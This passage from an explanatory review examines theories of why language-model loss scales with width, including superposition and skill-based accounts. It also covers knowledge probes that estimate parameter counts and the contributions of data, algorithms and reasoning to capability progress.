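Liu and colleagues then tested four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that scores tokens at the output. Every token had a nonzero vector, so they concluded that the models were in the strong regime. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, though the data were noisy. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, well below the point where the rule changes.

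They measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

loss = C / d^a + a constant

The fit used the same C and a for all models, with a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. These separate constants are necessary because even a perfect model can't predict every word. The fitted value of a was 0.91 ± 0.04, slightly below the predicted 1.

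The Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to study scaling, gave a similar result. Their loss falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows as d to the power 2.52. Multiplying the two exponents gives a = 0.88 ± 0.06.

This agreement is impressive because the toy model predicts a value near 1 without being fitted to language models. However, the test concerns output tokens, not the millions of features a model may use internally. The loss also kept falling with width even though the models had more than enough directions for their tokens. At a width of 512, d²/2 is about 131,000, more than twice a vocabulary of 50,000.

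We can't learn much from the measured overlaps either, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. The finding that every token had a nonzero vector is also unsurprising, because a token with a zero vector would get the same score in every context, and a model could hardly predict it well.

The biggest problem is that wider models are also larger in other ways. Among the Chinchilla models, doubling the width comes with about 5.7 times as many parameters and 1.4 times as many layers. A power law in width is therefore also a power law in parameters and in depth, and we can't tell from the fit which of them lowers the loss. Width can't be the only cause, since looped models and mixtures of experts can lower the loss without a wider residual stream.

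Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They suggest that the size-dependent loss is the sum of a representation term, which depends on width, and a processing term, which depends on depth. If developers choose width and depth well, the two terms should be similar in size and shrink together, so the total could follow 1/d even if superposition explains only part of it. They didn't measure the processing term, but they expect it to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers.

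Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements don't identify what causes loss to scale throughout the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how loss changes when researchers vary the network's width or the features' statistics. nGPT, a design that keeps its internal vectors at length 1, trains faster than ordinary transformers, which may count in favour of superposition. Liu and colleagues compare this constraint to their rule for strengthening superposition, but fixing the length could help training for other reasons.

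### Other explanations of the scaling law

Several other theories also predict power laws, and Liu and colleagues discuss the main ones:

- **Skills.** A model learns separate skills, starting with the most useful, and the loss comes from those it hasn't learned yet. The mathematics is the same as for weak superposition. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and their frequencies fall as 1/i^1.35, the loss falls with parameters to the power 0.35, as it does for Chinchilla.
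- **Data structure.** The data lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and a larger model approximates that surface more finely. How fast the loss falls depends on the shape of the data.
- **Averaging.** Many parts of the network do the same job with independent errors. A wider network averages over more of them, so its squared error falls as 1/d.

The averaging theory predicts the same power as strong superposition, so we couldn't tell them apart even if the measurements matched 1/d perfectly. Liu and colleagues object that the averaging theory mainly applies to networks with more capacity than their task needs, and they think language models aren't such networks. The theories based on skills and data structure are more flexible, which is also a weakness, because they can match the observed power if we choose suitable skill frequencies or a suitable surface.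 Strong superposition gives a value near 1 for a wide range of data.

Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Chen and colleagues in which superposition produces a power law in training time instead of width. Li cites a 2025 theory by Pan and colleagues that explains scaling by treating a language model as a compressor of text in which words and facts follow known frequency laws. These theories could all be partly right, since a wider model can have less interference and also learn rarer skills.

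### Capacity and benchmark scores

Guha suggested a more direct test, comparing his capacity estimates with benchmark scores, but left it for future work. A strong correlation might reveal what he calls a "representational scaling law", which could help designers choose a model's width.

Some of his own estimates match the models' abilities poorly. By his formula, Llama 3.1 70B has room for about 44 million directions, hardly more than the 40 million of Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model with a tenth of the parameters. Llama 2 70B, an outlier, has far more room than Llama 3.1 70B by the same formula, although it is the weaker model. Three models can't establish or rule out a correlation, but they show that one model can be far stronger than another with almost the same estimated capacity.

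The estimates depend more on the overlap between a model's token embeddings than on its width. At a width of 8,192, raising the tolerated overlap from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate almost a millionfold. If larger models benefited from as much room as possible, we might expect their embeddings to overlap at least as much as those of smaller models. Guha found the opposite and offers three explanations:

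1. There may be a limit to how many features are useful, so extra room brings little benefit.
2. Wide models may need smaller overlaps to work reliably, whatever this costs in capacity.
3. The smaller overlaps may simply accompany greater overall size.

Under the first explanation, capacity would predict ability only up to the limit. Under the second, a model with less room could be better because its features are easier to read, which would fit the toy model of Liu and colleagues. Under the third, a correlation between overlap and ability could come from parameters, training data or depth. Guha had few models wider than 6,000 dimensions and couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Typical overlaps also shrink with width for purely geometric reasons, as the comparison with random vectors showed.

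A useful test would therefore have to measure whether estimated capacity predicts benchmark scores better than parameter count and training data do. Without that comparison, almost any quantity that grows with model size could appear to predict ability.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Storage in the weights has a much clearer connection to performance. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li used this connection to estimate the parameter counts of models whose developers keep them secret. Each arbitrary fact, such as the year a museum opened, takes up space in the weights, so the more of these facts a model can state correctly, the more parameters it must have.

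Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, many of them about founding years or the work of little-known computer scientists, and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. He plotted the scores of 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, against the logarithm of their size. The relationship was close to a straight line, with each tenfold increase in parameters adding about 16 percentage points. Size explained 91% of the variance in scores.

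To test the method, Li removed one model at a time and estimated its size from the others. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. For a new model, the 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction. The method estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

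Part of this close fit comes from how Li built the test. He assigned questions to levels using six reference models of increasing size, and dropped any question that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one didn't. This favours questions that separate large models from small ones. But size also explained 90% of the variance in scores on SimpleQA, a separate test of short factual questions for which only ten models had published scores.

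A low score also doesn't always mean that a model lacks the knowledge. The estimated size of Anthropic's Claude Opus models fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, and Li attributes the drop to later versions declining to answer more often. Letting models reason first raised scores in 18 of 30 comparisons. The average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points, but one model gained 17, so recalling a stored fact can also take computation.

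Size affects how many facts a model knows, but the training text strongly affects which ones. Across 78 facts with data on Wikipedia views, an entity's views had a correlation of 0.77 with how often models knew the fact. For well-known entities, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding or opening year only 47% of the time. According to Li, this is because texts about a famous bridge nearly always give its name but rarely the year it opened.

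### Other abilities follow size less closely

Li also collected published scores on four common benchmarks: SimpleQA, MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a version of MMLU that relies more on reasoning) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The table shows how much of the variance in scores is explained by model size, both on each benchmark and on his knowledge questions for the same models. The last column gives the average monthly gain for models of the same size.

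| Test | Models | Explained by size | Knowledge questions, same models | Gain per month in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 99% | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 89% | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 90% | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 90% | 1.99 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the less a model's size explains its score, and the faster models of a given size improve. On GPQA Diamond, models of a given size gain about 24 points a year. Some of this difference between tests may come from how the scores were collected, because Li ran the knowledge questions himself under the same conditions, while developers reported the benchmark scores. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since SimpleQA scores also came from developers and followed size closely.

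Other researchers call this improvement the "Densing Law", under which the ability a model gets from each parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If the law applied to factual knowledge, scores on Li's questions would rise by 1.3 points a month for models of a fixed size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, he found a rise of only 0.13 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

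Li concludes that factual knowledge can't be compressed the way reasoning can. His data rule out a doubling every few months, but they don't rule out slower progress. The upper end of his 95% confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or about 4 points a year. Given how scores rise with size, that is the gain expected from increasing a model's parameter count by about 80% a year.

The number of parameters is therefore a good predictor of how many rare facts a model knows, but a much weaker predictor of how well it answers hard science questions. Li's results are about storage in the weights, and they don't show whether the room for features in the activations affects either ability.

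### Where the other gains come from

Better training data can improve a model without giving it more room for features. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of open model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, which is tiny by current standards, so the balance may differ in large models.

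Estimates for larger models also show rapid progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper that puts many benchmarks on one scale, found that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. That estimate includes training after pretraining, and measures how much less computation later models needed to match existing abilities. Training computation grows with the number of active parameters and the amount of text, so a model that matches an earlier one with less computation must use fewer active parameters, less text or both.

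In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan also explains that loss is an incomplete measure. It can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code.

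A table in a Japanese summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models and their scores on a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss score 130, 133 and 140. Even if width predicted loss perfectly, it would not predict these differences in score.

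Models such as o1 and o3 also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more computation without more storage. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For models without such reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year.

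### A sudden fall in loss

Recent data from OpenAI are harder to interpret. In November 2026, the company published its base models' loss on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models for the evaluation organisation METR. They calculated that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

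This could be a sign of better algorithms and data, but also of larger models. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. In that case, the break would reflect delayed growth in computation as well as new ideas.

Scores on Li's knowledge questions are consistent with GPT-5.5 being larger than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5, which was available by April 2026, scored 83%, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. From these scores, Li's method estimates about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 trillion for GPT-5.4, though the prediction intervals overlap. If the faster fall in loss came mainly from larger models, it would support storage as a predictor of loss, but if it came mainly from better data or training methods, it would be another example of progress that size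 doesn't explain. OpenAI doesn't publish the parameter counts that would settle this.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted in December 2026 that two capability indices showed no break in trend to match the fall in loss. They tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a base model can become much better at predicting text without an equally large gain on tests that allow long reasoning.

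It may not be possible to divide progress neatly between size and algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements in pretraining lowered the loss more when developers used more computation. Such an algorithm could make a large model much better and a small one only slightly better, so the value of extra storage would depend on the methods used to train the model.
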